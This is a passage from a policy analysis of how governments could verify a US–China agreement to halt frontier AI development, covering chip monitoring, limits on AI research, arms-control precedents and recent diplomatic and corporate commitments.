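The reports disagree about how much verification should rely on people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers as a full layer of verification, while Harack and colleagues think methods that depend on staff are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. The Soviet biological weapons programme gives some support to both views. A defector revealed its scale, but only 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention banning such weapons.

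Their agreement on the rest is weaker evidence because the groups overlap. Scher contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, helped write both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also considered only projects with thousands of chips, so their confidence does not apply to the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips.

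Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is testing network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to break the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which makes the project more credible than a company's own demonstration. Amodo reports no results from either project, and it has an interest in promoting the field. The timetables in the reports are therefore still based mainly on expert judgement.

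### Why a halt would include research

Better training methods could eventually make it possible to train models with banned capabilities on unmonitored chips. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 3.7×10^22 after three years. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone own without monitoring could then train it in about four weeks.

Sudden advances worry Scher and his colleagues more, because governments might get little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Researchers might also discover a different approach to AI that needs far less computing. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that would weaken verification. It allows work on particular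 applications, such as medical diagnosis. *The Closing Window* (2026) also concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how a government could check such limits. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent. Eight is half the number the draft would allow without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

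Other features of AI research make it easier to control. Many ideas that succeed in small trials fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more chips. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and most of them would obey the law. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut worldwide research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would produce a yearly gain of about 12 percent instead of a threefold one. Progress could slow less than this, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas, and AI systems may soon do much of the work.

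### Twenty-eight ways to check research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors need extensive access to private work |
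| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models do | Unknown chips remain outside the system |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for research methods and for models that can do research | They may delay a secret project but do not reveal it |

Scher acknowledges that five of these are not verification in the usual sense. For example, leaders could publicly order officials to report violations. This might discourage secret projects but would not detect them.

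Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best means of finding secret projects. Governments could offer rewards and asylum for an informant's family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also search laboratories, because researchers usually keep records of their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, which makes it weaker evidence for such searches.

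Scher prefers automated checks for declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and research notes and report only possible violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had seen all the relevant code and assessed it competently. A government could add resident auditors, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

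Under the draft agreement, inspectors would look for signs of forbidden research by reviewing large training runs before they began. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would submit its code and data, and inspectors would compare the methods with a list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar technique could have come from forbidden research. The run could not begin until the American and Chinese inspectors had both approved it. Because the review would expose valuable code, the draft requires supervised access and forbids inspectors to remove data.

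This approach resembles SALT II's use of flight tests. Inspectors who cannot monitor a laboratory may still detect its results when someone tries to use them on a large scale. The approach works best for methods that help only in large training runs, such as those Gundlach and colleagues identified. It cannot stop a state from applying new methods on chips that inspectors do not know about.

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it worse. Today a secret project needs chips and skilled people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems could do the research, a state would need only the chips, so whistleblowers and interviews would become less useful. *The Closing Window* adds that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may also refuse access to its classified research.

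Scher is unsure how easily governments could verify limits on research. He also warns that they could misuse verification powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate science. The risk depends heavily on the method, since a confidential channel for informants is much less intrusive than software that records everything a researcher does.

### Comparison with arms control

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I as precedents for parts of their draft. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a rule, not that the rule will work for AI.

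AI chips, like missile launchers, are expensive and come from a few manufacturers, and the number someone owns limits what they can do. But a silo stayed in one place and had one purpose, while a chip is small, easy to move and useful to civilian businesses. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 ICBM launchers, while the world now has millions of AI chips. A satellite photograph of a silo remained useful for weeks, but a large data centre could complete a forbidden training run in that time, so inspectors would need a continuous record of how the chips were used.

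Training runs resemble flight tests because both turn research into something usable, but most of the differences make AI harder to monitor. A new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights, which foreign radar could follow. An AI developer needs only one successful training run, which takes place inside a building, and can then copy the finished model at almost no cost. A government that discovered a banned training run afterwards could not be sure that its rival had deleted every copy of the model.

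The commentary on the draft compares activity logs to the telemetry that the two sides exchanged under START I. In both cases the monitored state produces the record, and the other side can compare it with independent measurements, from radar for a missile or power meters for a data centre. Inspectors can also check a log by repeating the computation, which was impossible with a missile flight. But logs could reveal more than the missile performance that telemetry disclosed, because the code and data from a training run could help a rival build the same model. The proposals for neutral data centres are meant to solve this problem.

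Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an inspiration. Joint tests of AI models are only a weak parallel, because the models keep changing, whereas the rock at the Shagan River nuclear test site stayed the same.

Calibrating sensors in a data centre would be a closer parallel. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to an owner's code would let inspectors learn which patterns of power use and network traffic belong to which kinds of work, so that they could classify later work from outside. As in 1988, a few cases with known answers would make remote measurements more useful. The calibration would lose its value when the owner changed its chips or methods. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power measurements alone would be reliable against a determined state.

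Arms control precedents offer the least help with verifying limits on research. The American negotiators of the ABM Treaty left laboratory work unrestricted partly because they could not monitor it. Scher is looking for ways to verify such limits on AI research, where a useful experiment may need only a few chips.

Optimists have a good argument that verification by computer program can protect secrets better than human inspection. Harack points out that a human inspector may notice and remember things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Both sides can examine a program in full and confirm that it reports only what they have agreed. If the hardware could resist attacks by major powers, this would greatly reduce the transparency–security trade-off for declared data centres, but it would not help anyone find undeclared ones.

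Even perfect verification would not stop a state from openly breaking the agreement. The draft lets states keep their chips so that people can continue to use existing AI models. A state that expelled the inspectors could therefore start a forbidden training run quickly, and in Gan's model, the longer a pause had lasted, the less time its rivals would have to respond. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they judge that the benefits of keeping the chips outweigh the shorter warning.

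### What governments and companies have agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

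An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence and foreign policy, notes that the arrangement includes no verification or enforcement and does not limit what either country may build. It compares the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such measures can prevent misunderstandings, but states can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

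The article is sceptical about going further because AI has many civilian uses and cheating would be hard to detect. Governments also do not want to disclose what their systems can do, or to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge. These are strong objections to an agreement now, but weaker objections to continuing to develop monitoring equipment, which would take years to prepare and might make some governments more willing to negotiate.

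Human control is the issue on which the United States and China have come closest to a shared rule. In 2024 they agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese account of the September summit said that "AI must be kept under human control". Such promises are very hard to verify because outsiders cannot observe how much an officer relied on a machine's advice. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

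Some companies have asked for better verification. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised the same.

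Evaluators inside a company could observe research that an outside tester would miss. The draft agreement similarly proposes placing auditors from the United States and China in organisations that pose a high risk. But the companies' pledges are voluntary and give no foreign government a right of access. A rival government would also have to trust the evaluators' judgement about evidence it could not see, as readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to.
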